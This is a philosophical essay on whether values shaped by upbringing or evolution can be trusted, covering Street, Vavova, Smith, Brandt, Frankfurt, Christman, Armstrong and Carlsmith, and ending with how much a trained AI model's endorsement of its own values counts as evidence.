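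This matters for the twins, because evolution can't explain the difference between them. As Street notes, natural selection explains patterns across a population, such as the general human concern for kin, not the attitudes of particular people. Her parents' example is enough to explain why Ana puts relatives further ahead of strangers than Bea does, without appeal to any truth about what people owe their kin, so Street's second condition holds. It is less clear that the first does, because the two homes taught mostly the same morality, and treating their one difference as a distortion would cast doubt on very little else.

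### What remains when every moral belief is under suspicion

Many realists answer Street by pointing to moral truths that fit the evolutionary story. Derek Parfit replied that pain is bad and that we have strong reasons to promote our children's survival, so the beliefs that selection gave us are not badly mistaken. David Enoch assumed only that survival is at least somewhat good. If it is, selection pushed people towards a truth by favouring creatures that value survival, without anyone having to perceive that truth.

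Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, tries to avoid depending on such an assumption. He argues that the realist can accept one horn of the dilemma if a single normative claim is true and the other horn if it is false, so the dilemma adds nothing to the realist's existing worries.

Street objects that replies like Parfit's assume the judgements she has called into question. In *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, Vavova compares them to the reply of a patient whose optometrist says that his colour vision may be faulty. The patient points to a chair and says that it is blue and looks blue to him, so his eyes must be fine. Vavova also sees why realists are unmoved, since it is hard to find anything less doubtful than that pain is bad.

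In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* (2014), Vavova accepts the independence requirement, so she agrees that people can't defend their suspect moral beliefs by relying on them. But she asks what they have left to reason with once they set every moral belief aside. To show that our moral beliefs are probably mistaken, the debunker must claim that the true moral beliefs differ from those that helped our ancestors reproduce. Most of us accept this claim, partly because we think racial discrimination is wrong, even though suspicion of people who look different may have been useful to our ancestors. But the belief that racial discrimination is wrong is itself a moral judgement, and the debunker has told us not to use any.

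Vavova argues that if we set aside all our moral judgements, then for all we know morality could be about anything, even throwing ourselves off cliffs, so we cannot estimate how far evolution has led us away from it. If the debunker lets us keep some moral judgements, the realist can rely on the judgement that pain is bad. An argument against realism about every kind of reason, including reasons for belief, has a worse problem, because it takes away our reason to accept its conclusion.

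Vavova concludes that debunking arguments tend to be weaker the more beliefs they target. Suppose you and Anne disagree about abortion but agree on most other moral questions, while you and Clarisse agree on none. Anne's disagreement gives you more reason for doubt, because you share enough with her to judge which of you is likely to be wrong. A narrow debunking argument likewise leaves you enough beliefs to judge whether you are likely to be wrong. In hiring studies, people favoured candidates with stereotypically white names over candidates with identical CVs but stereotypically Black names. Someone who learns this can set aside her impression of a candidate and still know that a name is irrelevant to the job.

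Vavova's conclusion is less persuasive when the cause is plainly random. Suppose a coin toss determines which of two incompatible moral codes a child learns. When the child finds out, she doesn't need to know what morality requires to see that at least one of the codes is mistaken and that the result of the toss didn't depend on which was better. Vavova could answer that the child is still assuming that the coin is unrelated to moral truth, but that assumption comes mostly from what we know about coins.

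A similar question arises about evolution. Vavova notes in the later paper that natural selection favors beliefs that help us survive, whether or not they are true, yet it gave us mostly true beliefs about cliffs and tigers. So a process can be reliable without being aimed at truth. *The Real Problem with Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* also argues that debunkers conflate two claims, one plausibly true but irrelevant to what we should believe, the other relevant but false. Vavova thinks her own reply shows that evolution gives us no reason to believe that our moral beliefs are mistaken, but she does not claim to have shown that they are reliable.

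Her discussion also makes it harder to single out Ana's partiality. Peter Singer and Joshua Greene used evolution to discredit some common intuitions, including the feeling that people near us have a stronger claim on our help, but trusted impartial judgements more. Vavova cites Kahane's reply that if selection gave us altruism towards a few people, impartial altruism extends the same disposition and should be suspect too. By that reasoning, Bea can't dismiss Ana's loyalty as a relic of evolution and credit her own concern for strangers to pure reason, especially since both twins learned their views at home.

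### When two communities mean different things by "good"

Some realists, including Richard Boyd, identify moral facts with ordinary natural facts. Street asks them to imagine two communities whose attitudes have led them to use the word "good" for different natural properties. Each community speaks truly in its own sense of the word. Street argues that if attitudes fix what the word refers to, no standard independent of everyone's attitudes makes one sense better than the other, so the view is not robustly realist.

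Timothy Williamson answers this in *Good as Usual* (2025). According to Clarke-Doane's *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026), Williamson asks why the absence of a real disagreement should show that the communities aren't both stating mind-independent truths. Their history explains which property each word refers to, as it does with any word, but it doesn't follow that the property depends on anyone's mind. Williamson adds that the communities could still disagree about which of them draws the more natural distinction, meaning the one that better fits the divisions in the world. The reply defends the independence of moral facts, but it doesn't explain how selection could have led people to the right ones.

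Clarke-Doane thinks the reply is correct but leaves out what people wanted from realism, an answer to the question of what to do. To apply his argument to the twins, suppose that by "ought" Ana means something that gives relatives extra weight, and Bea means something that counts everyone equally. They could learn and agree on every truth about both properties, and they would still have to decide which "ought" to consult before voting on the burglary bill. Learning that one of the properties is more natural wouldn't help. Clarke-Doane borrows an example from Matti Eklund, in which two communities use "tasty" for different properties. If one property turned out to be more fundamental, nobody would conclude that the people who used the word for it had better taste in food.

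He concludes that no factual knowledge settles what to do, and that the only philosophers who avoid this problem are those who think a judgement about what one ought to do is fundamentally a decision rather than a belief. Realists can deny that there is a gap by saying that deciding what to do just is deciding what one ought to do in the ordinary sense. But if the gap exists, Ana's household might have taught her nothing false and still have determined which set of truths she acts on, and her choice between them would be neither true nor false.

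### Street's alternative to realism

Street answers by reversing the order of explanation, writing in "Coming to Terms with Contingency" (2012) that things are "valuable ultimately because we value them". *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* (Greif 2025) sets out Street's position, Humean constructivism. On this view, a person has a reason to do something if the judgement that she has this reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of her other value judgements, given the non-evaluative facts.

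One of her examples has two simple organisms, one that values only its own survival and one that values only its own death. Neither is mistaken, because neither has a second value by which to assess the one it has. When they meet a poisonous plant, the first has a reason not to eat it and the second has a reason to eat it, whether or not they know it is poisonous.

Street can't treat the rules of this scrutiny as independent moral truths without giving up her theory, so she says they are part of what valuing is. Suppose Joe claims that he absolutely must be home before midnight and knows that the last train is his only way home, but sees no reason at all to catch it. On her account, he has failed to make a value judgement, rather than made a bad one.

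The Darwinian dilemma doesn't arise for this view. Natural selection helped give us the values that make breaking a leg bad, so it is no coincidence that selection also inclined us to think it bad. In the 2012 paper, Street accepts that a person who came into the world with radically different values would have, or come to have, radically different reasons. The same reasoning should apply to values that come from upbringing. On this account, Ana's parents gave her some of the values on which her reasons depend, rather than distorting her view of some truth about kinship.

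She can still be wrong in two ways. She can have the facts wrong, as when she supports the bill because of the false statistic, or she can hold a value that conflicts with her others. Street's example of the second is a man who thinks that someone's belonging to another group is a reason to treat that person worse. His judgement is mistaken if it would not survive a comparison with the rest of what he values. Knowing where a value came from can help expose either kind of error, since it helps a person find a false belief behind the value, but the origin is not itself an error.

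Vavova doubts in her later paper that giving up realism is enough to escape the debunker. Anyone who thinks morality is about more than spreading one's genes, realist or not, has to admit that true moral beliefs and adaptive ones don't always coincide. A constructivist can admit this because she can find out where they differ by comparing each tendency with the person's other values. Those values have an evolutionary history too, but on her view there is no further standard that they might all fail to meet.

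### The coherent Caligula

The view is hard to accept when someone's values are consistent but monstrous or bizarre. Allan Gibbard described an ideally coherent Caligula, who wants above all to make others suffer, has his facts right, and holds no value that conflicts with this aim. Parfit described a man who cares about his pain in the usual way except when it will fall on a future Tuesday, so he would accept agony on a Tuesday to avoid mild discomfort on any other day. Street calls such people ideally coherent eccentrics, and in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009) she accepted that they may have no reason to change. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* reports that some philosophers consider this a serious problem for the theory.

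Street defends the result by asking readers to imagine such characters in full. A real emperor who tortured people would almost certainly have had friends, fears and some wish for others' good opinion, and his cruelty might well have conflicted with these. The coherent Caligula has none of these and is more like an alien than a wicked man. Under the theory, the rest of us still have excellent reasons, drawn from our own values, to stop him. But if a brutal childhood made him what he is, learning this would give him no reason to change. Many people will find that harder to accept than any claim about independent moral truths.

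Greif has a different objection, that the theory leaves too little room for mistakes about one's own values. Alex likes smoking, but he cares more about his health and about projects he hopes to complete in his seventies. He understands all this, says "To hell with it!" and goes on smoking. Street would like to say that Alex may be underestimating how much his health matters to him. Greif answers that Alex may have changed his values, and that nothing in the theory distinguishes the two cases. This answer seems hasty, because there can be a fact about whether a friend has changed his values or is only ignoring them for an evening, even though we often can't tell which. His regret the next morning would be evidence that he was only ignoring them.

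Two of Greif's other points are more troubling for anyone who wants to correct a starting point. When values conflict, the result can depend on which one the person considers first. If Joe starts from his wish for a long life, he concludes he should give up smoking. If he starts from his enjoyment of smoking, he concludes he needn't live so long. Street says Joe should begin with his strongest values because they are more truly his. But Greif argues that someone who began with a weaker value would still be valuing, if perhaps badly, so Street's rule doesn't follow from what valuing is.

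He also describes a person who reasons carelessly and drops a value that fitted well with all her others. Her remaining values now support different reasons, and she no longer has any reason to hold the value she dropped by mistake. Suppose that Ana grew more partial to her family only because of an argument she happened to hear first, and that over the years she adjusted her other values to match. Her partiality might have failed the test before the adjustment, but it passes afterwards. The theory can therefore reject a value acquired by accident only until the person's other values have been adjusted to fit it.

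It is also somewhat unclear what belongs to a person's evaluative starting point. Walden (2018), in *Practical Reason Not as Such*, imagines Igor, who grew up in a culture of honour. When a man insults him, Igor challenges him to a duel. At a museum, he joins the queue without considering whether to walk past it. Walden compares such habits to the grammar of a language. They make some actions obvious to Igor and keep others from occurring to him, but they don't give him aims. Walden thinks they are neither ordinary values nor part of practical reason as such, but that they may still help to determine which value judgements are correct for a person. If Ana's upbringing works like this, she may never have weighed a prisoner's interests against her brother's, because the prisoner didn't come to mind.

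### Whether fully rational people would agree

Street calls her constructivism Humean because different starting points can lead to different reasons. Kantian constructivists such as Christine Korsgaard think that anyone who reasons about what to do is committed to the same moral requirements, whatever she values, so on their view even Caligula would have reason to stop.

Michael Smith reached a similar conclusion in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He argued that a person has reason to do what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational. A fully rational person has no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones, and she has made her desires as coherent and unified as she can. Smith claimed that all fully rational people would converge, wanting the same things for anyone in the same circumstances. He thought that if their wants still depended on the desires they happened to start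 with, those wants would be arbitrary and so would give nobody a reason.

Smith's account comes close to treating every starting point as an irrelevant influence. If two people still differ after ideal reflection, that is a sign that one of them was not fully rational. If neither has made a mistake, then neither has the reasons they thought they had.

Smith counted people's tastes as part of their circumstances. If one person enjoys wine and another beer, fully rational people could agree that each should have what she enjoys. Similarly, everyone might agree that people should give some priority to their own relatives, so Ana should favour her relatives and Bea hers. This doesn't settle how much priority they should give, unless Ana's stronger loyalty also counts as a circumstance. If it does, the convergence claim risks becoming trivial, since we could turn any disagreement about values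 into a difference in circumstances.

David Sobel argued in "Do the Desires of Rational Agents Converge?" (1999) that Smith had not given good grounds for expecting convergence. One likely weakness is the demand for coherence. A person makes her desires more coherent by keeping some and adjusting the rest to fit, and people who start with different desires can do this equally well and still end up with very different ones, as the coherent Caligula illustrates. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of Kantian constructivism similarly argue that its defenders can guarantee agreement only by relying on realist assumptions they claim to do without.

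Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill also doubt that people will converge. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for the research organization Forethought, they think it unlikely that most people would come to accept the correct ethical view and be moved to act on it. Without an independent moral truth, they see little reason for people with different intuitions to agree. If there is such a truth, people might learn it and not care. The essay is a forecast about actual societies, so it does not refute a claim about fully rational people. But if the forecast is right, Smith cannot cite a trend towards agreement as support.

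How much a surviving difference should worry Ana depends on how likely convergence was in the first place. Some assumed figures show why. Suppose she gives the convergence claim a probability of 0.2. She and Bea reflect for years, though not perfectly, and still disagree about kin. If the claim is true, the chance of that result is perhaps 0.3, and if it is false, perhaps 0.9. Her probability for the claim should now be

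(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.08

On these figures, the disagreement is mainly a reason to doubt that fully rational people would converge, and only slightly a reason to doubt her loyalty. For someone who began almost certain of convergence, the disagreement would be a much stronger reason to doubt their own loyalty.

### Ana's loyalty to kin

Street, Smith and a realist would all have Ana start by comparing her loyalty with her other values. She may believe that the law should treat all families alike, yet support a bill because it protects her own at the expense of other people's sons. For a realist, the conflict is evidence that she has made a mistake somewhere. For Street, a value is mistaken because it loses the comparison, and for Smith, Ana is not fully rational while the conflict lasts.

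Suppose that Ana's loyalty survives a comparison with her own values, and that Bea's impartiality survives a comparison with hers. The realist should still be worried. If there is a truth about how much extra weight relatives deserve, at least one twin has it wrong, and neither was better placed to discover it because of the home she grew up in. Vavova's objection to sweeping debunking arguments doesn't protect Ana, because the twins agree about enough other things to have common ground from which to judge. Ana should be less confident that her family deserves as much priority as she gives it, and Bea should be less confident that hers deserves none. It is unclear how far either should move, for the same reason that Hanson's condition did not determine which prior should replace 0.7 and 0.3.

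On Street's view, Ana has nothing left to correct. She has stronger reasons to favour her family than Bea has to favour hers, and the accident that placed them in different homes explains this difference without discrediting it. The twins may have to settle their disagreement by a vote or a bargain. Smith would tell them to keep looking for a mistake, because he thinks two fully rational people could not differ about how much weight kinship deserves. If they never found one, he would have to conclude either that they hadn't looked hard enough or that neither of them ever had a reason.

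## The view that a person's own informed endorsement decides

Under the endorsement test, a person keeps an influence she would accept if she were informed about it and discounts one she would reject. Ana can find out how she came by her loyalty to relatives and then decide whether she accepts that influence. She doesn't first have to settle what makes a value correct or whether there are independent moral truths, and she and Bea don't have to end up agreeing. But anyone who defends the test has to explain what information Ana needs, and why her verdict should count when the influences she is judging also shaped her.

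### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Richard Brandt proposed a forerunner of the test, which he called cognitive psychotherapy, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). A person repeatedly calls to mind information relevant to one of her desires, as vividly as she can and at suitable moments. Brandt counts the desire as rational if it would survive this process and irrational if it would fade. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, explains that she may draw on the accepted science of her day, other facts that publicly accessible evidence supports, and logic. Brandt described the reflection as value-free because nobody tells her what she ought to want.

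Brandt's theory has two stages, as Loeb (1995) summarizes it. First, the person's desires are corrected by facts and logic. An action is then rational if someone with the corrected desires would perform it when fully informed. Brandt wanted to replace the phrase "the best thing to do" with "the rational thing to do", which he thought kept everything that was clear in the older phrase.

Brandt relied on the psychology of conditioning, according to which people acquire many likings and aversions by association and lose them when the association keeps failing. He listed four kinds of mistaken desire:

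- **Desires that depend on false beliefs.** A student wants to become a doctor only because she thinks her father would be heartbroken otherwise. In fact he would be just as happy if she taught.
- **Desires that other people aroused artificially.** A boy's family sneers at manual work, and he grows up with a horror of carpentry that he would never have acquired by working with wood.
- **Desires that generalize from untypical examples.** One bad-tempered dog bites a child, who then dislikes all dogs.
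- **Desires that early deprivation exaggerated.** A man who was poor as a child craves money long after he has more than he can spend.

All four descriptions concern a desire's history, but on Brandt's theory history alone doesn't make a desire irrational. The horror of carpentry is irrational only if it would fade as the boy thought about what carpentry is like. If Ana's loyalty to kin stays the same no matter how often she pictures the prisoners' families, it is rational, even though it came entirely from her parents.

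This gives a strange advantage to desires that people acquire early and hold stubbornly. Brandt wanted his theory to stay close to real psychology, so he counted a desire as irrational "only to the extent that repeated self-stimulations would actually diminish it". The philosopher Adrian Piper quotes this in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, and objects that there is no real distinction between desires that would conceivably fade and those that would actually fade, because "would" already refers to an imagined process. This objection seems hasty, since we can conceive of a dropped glass bouncing and still know that it would break. But even if the distinction is sound, Brandt's theory implies that a prejudice is rational if no amount of repetition could weaken it, while a milder form of the same prejudice is irrational.

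Velleman's own objection is that a person can't bring a bare fact to mind. She has to represent it in words or images, and the same fact may affect her desires differently depending on which she uses. Ana could represent the harm of burglary as a rate per thousand homes or as a photograph of a ransacked bedroom, and a longer sentence as a number of months or as a child's birthdays without a father. Brandt's instruction to be vivid doesn't determine the choice, since the photograph and the birthdays are both vivid.

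Brandt might tell Ana to use every representation, but she would still have to decide how long to dwell on each. In *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of the same book, Piper reports Brandt's admission that people can't hold all the features of several options in mind adequately, or even equally, at the same time. Brandt concluded that they should do their best and would necessarily fall short of ideal rationality. Ana could end up with different desires if she spent a month on the photograph and an hour on the birthdays than if she did the reverse. We can't say which division would be fair without a view about how much each harm matters, and Brandt's reflection was supposed to be free of such views. The objection has less force against desires that depend on a plain mistake. The student, for instance, will lose interest in medicine however she pictures her father's indifference to it.

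### Bob and his Christian upbringing

In Yudkowsky's version, the deciding factor is a person's own opinion of the causes of her desires, which Brandt doesn't consider. In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Yudkowsky (2008) answers an objection from the philosopher Richard Chappell. On Yudkowsky's account, when Bob says that abortion is wrong, he is talking about what his own morality forbids. Chappell objected that if Bob's morality does forbid abortion, Sally could hardly disagree with him.

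Yudkowsky denies that we may suppose this, because people can be wrong about their own morality. He thinks of a morality as a compact specification from which opinions unfold, and compares it to a Turing machine, a very simple model of a computer. One Turing machine with six states and two symbols writes more than 10¹⁴³⁹ ones before it stops, and nobody could see this by glancing at its description. Similarly, Bob cannot directly see everything his morality implies. He may have false beliefs about what a fetus is aware of. He may also have worked out his idea of a person while confused about consciousness, so that he would state different principles if he understood it.

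A less obvious error comes from Bob's past. He grew up as a Christian and now considers that cultural influence on his moral thinking invalid. Unknown to him, it still distorts how he adds up his values for and against abortion. He thinks the moral beliefs he now accepts forbid abortion, but the prohibition is left over from his childhood and doesn't follow from those beliefs.

Some assumed numbers make the error easier to see. Suppose that the considerations Bob accepts carry a weight of 5 against abortion and 6 in favour of allowing it, and that his upbringing adds 3 to the case against without his noticing. He compares 8 with 6 and concludes that abortion is wrong. Without the extra 3, he would conclude that it is not wrong. He keeps everything else he learned from Christians, including any belief in honesty or mercy that he still accepts, because only Bob's own rejection of an influence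 justifies removing it. If he had looked back on his religious education with approval, the extra 3 would have been part of his morality.

The example works only if some of the 5 comes from something other than Bob's church. If everything he feels about unborn life came from the church, subtracting its contribution would not leave an opinion of his own. We would need to know what he would have felt after a different upbringing, and there are many he could have had.

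Yudkowsky mentions in passing that he and Robin Hanson seem to disagree about how far to take Bob's word for what his morals are, but he doesn't say which of them would take it further. Bob has said two things that may conflict: that abortion is wrong, and that his Christian upbringing shouldn't count. Someone who trusts the general rule more will correct Bob's opinion of abortion, while someone who trusts that opinion more may conclude that he has rejected less of his upbringing than he thinks. The obvious test is to show Bob how his upbringing affects his view of abortion and see which statement he withdraws.

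In Yudkowsky's proposal for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a machine would predict whether a person wants a particular desire included in their volition before working out what that volition favours. This step comes from the clause about extrapolating as we wish. Yudkowsky thought the whole procedure should be consistent under reflection, meaning that people who understood how it treated their desires would want their desires treated that way.

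He was much more cautious about letting people do this to one another. A friend should not act on any extrapolation that Fred wouldn't readily accept, and if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his view decides. People are bad at extrapolating, and they like to interfere in other people's lives in the name of helping them. Under this rule, Sally may tell Bob what she suspects about his upbringing, but she may not treat him as a secret supporter of abortion rights.

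Chappell replied in the comments that Bob might be irrational in a way that no information could cure. Bob might insist that abortion is wrong even though this conflicts with other things he says, and only brain surgery could change his mind. Chappell would still call Bob mistaken, but he doubted that Yudkowsky could if Bob's morality depends on what Bob would believe after hearing the facts and arguments. Another commenter raised the opposite worry, that an advanced AI could probably persuade Bob of almost anything. Yudkowsky answered that what a morality implies should not include everything a superintelligence could talk a person into. Both comments show that the extrapolation needs a standard other than Bob's actual reactions for telling good changes of mind from bad ones.

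### Present approval and personal history

As an adult, Bob looks back on his upbringing and rejects it. Philosophers who study autonomy, or what makes desires and choices a person's own, disagree about whether the person's past is relevant at all.

In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), Harry Frankfurt compared two drug addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug but doesn't want the craving to move him to act. The willing addict craves it too, and is glad that the craving moves him. Frankfurt used the term "second-order volition" for a wish about which desire should lead to action. He thought that the willing addict, unlike the unwilling one, has made the craving his own. In his view, how either man became addicted makes no difference. Frankfurt later said explicitly that how people come to identify with a desire is irrelevant to whether they act on it freely.

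John Christman thought this left out how a person comes to have a desire. In "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991), he proposed that a desire is a person's own if she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. He also required that her lack of resistance not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and that her reflection be at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

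Suppose someone slips a man a drug that gives him both a passion for gambling and a wholehearted approval of that passion. Frankfurt has to say that the passion is now the man's own, while Christman can say that it isn't, because the man would have resisted if he had noticed what was happening. Christman seems right here. But suppose a girl complains bitterly through years of compulsory piano lessons and grows up to love the piano. Her love of music fails Christman's condition as he first stated it, because she knew what was happening and resisted it. Frankfurt's view fits her better, since she is grateful to her parents and would never give up playing. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), Christman asked instead whether a person would feel alienated from a trait if she reflected on its history under a variety of conditions. By this test the pianist's love of music is her own, because she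 would not feel alienated from it.

Christman's condition is fairly clear about some of Ana's influences. If she had noticed that she was favouring an argument because she heard it first, she would have resisted. She would presumably not have resisted coming to think, as she watched her parents look after her grandmother, that families should do such things. However, it is unclear whether the younger or the older Ana is supposed to do the resisting. At four she had hardly any values with which to judge what her parents were teaching her, and although she has plenty at thirty, she got many of them from her parents.

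### A woman who approves of her indoctrination

Suppose Ruth grew up in a sect whose members believe that doubt is a sickness and that good teachers protect children from it. As an adult, she reads an accurate account of how her teachers shamed children who asked questions, made them repeat the doctrines every day, and told them frightening stories about people who had left. Ruth disputes none of this. She is grateful to her teachers for sparing her the confusion she sees in outsiders.

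If only informed approval matters, Ruth can keep both her faith and her fear of doubt. Frankfurt would not object as long as her approval is wholehearted. Brandt's procedure probably wouldn't remove them either, since she can dwell on the facts about her schooling every morning and feel more thankful for it each time.

Christman can object that Ruth's teachers inhibited her ability to reflect. Ruth will answer that they improved it, just as a doctor improves someone's breathing by curing an infection. To overrule her, we need an account, independent of her agreement, of what damages reflection. DiPaolo and Simpson's description of indoctrination as involving shame, appeals to loyalty and distrust of outsiders is a good candidate. But if we use it, Ruth's endorsement no longer decides the question by itself.

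Asking whether Ruth also endorses the standards behind her endorsement doesn't provide an independent test, because she does endorse them and she learned them in the sect too. Gary Watson made a related point against Frankfurt in "Free Agency" (1975). A desire about one's desires is only another desire, so it isn't clear why it should have any special authority. If a third-order desire has to approve it, a fourth-order desire has to approve the third, and so on. Frankfurt answered that a person can commit herself to a desire so decisively that no question remains for higher-order desires to settle. This may stop the regress, but it doesn't distinguish Ruth's case from others, because she is as decisive as anyone.

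Varying the conditions in which Ruth reflects would help more. She could live for a year among people who question things freely and are no more confused than her family, then reread the account of her schooling. If she approves of her education only while she lives in the sect, her approval is little evidence of what she would think on reflection. If she still approves wherever she lives, a defender of the endorsement test should probably accept her approval. Many people will still think she is wrong, and they can say so, but they will be relying on a belief about what is good for people, not on Ruth's own values.

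### Seven Armstrongs

Ruth's past determined what she approves of today. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes a different danger in a LessWrong post called "Mahatma Armstrong". He worries that a person could approve of every change in his values and still arrive somewhere terrible. He imagines seven successive versions of himself:

1. Armstrong 1 wants to care more about other people.
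2. Armstrong 2 gives all humans equal weight and cares more about animals.
3. Armstrong 3 sees no reason to rank humans above animals, so he extends equal concern to every sentient creature.
4. Armstrong 4 finds the boundary of sentience arbitrary and extends his concern to all living things.
5. Armstrong 5 finds the boundary of life unclear too, because of cases like viruses, and decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty.
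6. Armstrong 6 thinks there may be beauty in anything, and makes himself value everything.
7. Armstrong 7 can't bear to see animals eating one another and destroying valuable rocks. He decides to wipe out all life and preserve the remaining objects in a world where nothing changes.

Armstrong claims only that this could happen. He gives the last version's values no credit for having developed from his own, since torture could also lead him step by step to accept any values. He imagines a critic objecting that, unlike under torture, he wanted to follow this path. He replies that now he knows where it leads, he wants a different one. If his first and last selves disagree badly, he wants the first to prevail.

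The example shows that approval doesn't carry over from one step to the next. Write x → y to mean that self x, knowing what self y would be like, approves of becoming y. Then all of

1 → 2, 2 → 3, 3 → 4, 4 → 5, 5 → 6, 6 → 7

can be true while 1 → 7 is false. A designer can require each self to approve only of its immediate successor, and the process may then end with Armstrong 7. Or the designer can require Armstrong 1 to approve of every later self, which rules Armstrong 7 out.

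The stricter rule has a serious problem, as commenters on the post pointed out. A committed racist might reject every version of himself that had stopped being racist, and so never change. One commenter imagined an eighteenth-century man who refuses to support rights for Black people because the same reasons would lead to rights for women. He is right about what the reasons imply, but reflection should have removed his horror at the conclusion. Other commenters suggested allowing only two or three steps, or letting the first and last selves argue until the first was convinced. The limit on steps is arbitrary. The argument between the selves has to exclude hypnosis and clever manipulation, and the two selves may not agree about what counts as manipulation.

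Several commenters also thought Armstrong had made his later selves too stupid. If they really reasoned better than he does, they would notice that the lack of a sharp boundary between sentient and non-sentient creatures doesn't make a virus as sentient as a dog. That criticism of this particular chain is fair, but a chain without bad arguments could also end with a self whose values the first self would hate. The example of the coherent Caligula showed that a person can have monstrous values without making any mistake of fact or logic.

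CEV has a partial safeguard against such an ending. Yudkowsky uses the word *distance* for how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person's present self. The person would readily agree to a short-distance wish once it was explained, would need long education and argument to agree to a medium-distance one, and would find a long-distance one incomprehensible. The more distant a wish is, the less power it should have to make things happen, but distant wishes keep much more power to prevent things. In Yudkowsky's example, there is an 80 per cent chance that our remote future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. This is a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake today, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

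Under this rule, Armstrong 7 would have little power to carry out his plan. He could still cause trouble with his vetoes, because he objects to animals eating other animals and to anyone breaking a rock. The rule also weakens the influence of future selves who have seen a truth we can't yet understand.

### Choosing between idealizations

Armstrong imagines one path, but the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks that many paths have some claim to be ideal, that they may lead to different values, and that nothing about the person determines which path has authority. He asks how anyone who defines value by idealization is supposed to choose a path.

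One answer is that the process should give the person full information, whatever she thinks of the process. Carlsmith finds this the most attractive proposal but doubts that it is enough. He imagines a novel that turns its readers into egoists without false statements or bad arguments. An altruist who learns that it would do this to him considers it brainwashing, but if he read it, he would think it had enlightened him. He already knows all the facts about what the book does to people, and they don't settle whether an ideal version of himself would have read it. They also don't determine the order in which he should read everything else, and a different order could leave him with different values.

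Someone might instead let the person's present attitudes determine the process of reflection, as Yudkowsky does when he appeals to the people we wish we were. But she may be as divided about how to reflect as she is about everything else. Even if she isn't, Carlsmith sees no reason why her wishes about her desires should always outrank the desires themselves. Bob's rejection of his upbringing and his conviction about abortion are both attitudes he holds. If we always side with the rejection, Bob can never be wrong about what he rejects.

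We can't use a person's idealized attitudes to choose the idealization process, because we would already need a process to find out what those attitudes are. Requiring only that the process produce someone who approves of it is far too weak. A person brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would approve of the brainwashing, since it led her to make more paperclips. More reflection doesn't solve the problem. If ten copies of Carlsmith thought for a thousand years and checked one another's reasoning, he could still ask why there weren't a hundred copies, or a second team to check the first.

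Carlsmith concludes that the person has to choose which of her possible selves to listen to, and that in choosing she partly creates her values. She can treat these selves as advisers whose advice doesn't bind her. If nearly all of them warn her against something, she has good reason to take the warning seriously. Carlsmith expects, for instance, that hardly any plausible ideal version of himself would devote its life to eating bricks. One of his friends was upset to think that his own ideal self might be like the Harry Potter villain Voldemort. Carlsmith answers that the friend would be free to reject that self and whatever in him had led to it.

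This plausibly describes what reflection feels like, and it explains why Armstrong is entitled to refuse to become Armstrong 7. But it loses much of what people wanted from idealization. If different processes give different answers and the person must choose between them, an AI that is supposed to act on what she would want can't work out what that is by calculation alone. Her starting point also still influences her choice. Ana might listen to a possible self who stayed close to her family, and Bea to one who travelled, each for reasons she learned in her own household.

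### No self chooses its own origins

Some philosophers are not alarmed that chance and other people shaped the endorsing self, because this is true of every possible self. Galen Strawson argued that nobody can be ultimately responsible for what they are like. To be responsible for my character, I would have to have chosen it on the basis of principles or preferences that I had also chosen. Choosing those would require earlier principles or preferences, and so on without end, so no one has ever made the first choice. Strawson concluded that ultimate moral responsibility is impossible.

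*On the incoherence of pure self-creation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws a more comforting conclusion from the same regress. It argues that since not even God could control his own origins, it makes no sense to require this of a person before her values can be her own. She is fully autonomous if her values are coherent, she endorses them on reflection, and they shape what she does in ways she would want. The post applies the standard compatibilist reply that people can be free even though earlier causes made them what they are. It adds that deliberate design threatens autonomy no more than natural selection does, because the person being shaped controls neither.

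The reply refutes one bad argument, that Ana's loyalty isn't really hers because her parents gave it to her. By that reasoning, nothing would be hers, including any impartial standpoint from which she might criticize her loyalty. But the reply also defends Ruth's values, which are coherent and which she endorses and lives by. And the fact that nobody chooses their origins doesn't make all origins equally good, since some first teachers encourage questions and others punish them.

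The reply also leaves open whether endorsement is evidence that the values are good. Endorsement can be weaker evidence when the people who taught the values also intended to produce it. Ruth's teachers intended her to approve of her schooling, so we would expect her gratitude whether or not they taught her well. Natural selection also gave people many of their inclinations, but without any plan to make them approve of natural selection.

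### Endorsement by a trained model

The post grew out of a conversation with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, about the document that describes the character Anthropic wants it to have. Claude wrote that its values seemed to match the document, but that it couldn't tell whether its endorsement was itself a product of training. After reading the compatibilist reply, Claude wrote that it helped. We can't learn much from that answer, since training may also dispose a model to agree with a reassuring argument.

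In its 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic treats whether Claude's values are its own as a separate question from whether Claude's endorsement shows that they are right. It hopes that Claude can hold its values as its own, and observes that everyone's character comes from somewhere. But Anthropic acknowledges that training on the document influences whether Claude endorses it, so it does not treat that endorsement as strong evidence that the company got things right. It wants to know where Claude disagrees, and says its decisions could change as a result.

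There is a good reason to treat agreement and disagreement differently. Suppose that a developer is as likely to have chosen good values as bad ones. Training is so effective that a model will endorse good values 98 per cent of the time and bad ones 95 per cent of the time. If the model endorses its values, the probability that they are good rises only from 0.5 to

0.98 / (0.98 + 0.95) ≈ 0.51

If it rejects them, the probability falls to

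0.02 / (0.02 + 0.05) ≈ 0.29

These figures are invented, and a model might reject its values because of a fault in its training. But if training pushes strongly towards agreement, agreement provides almost no evidence, and disagreement can be informative because it is rare.

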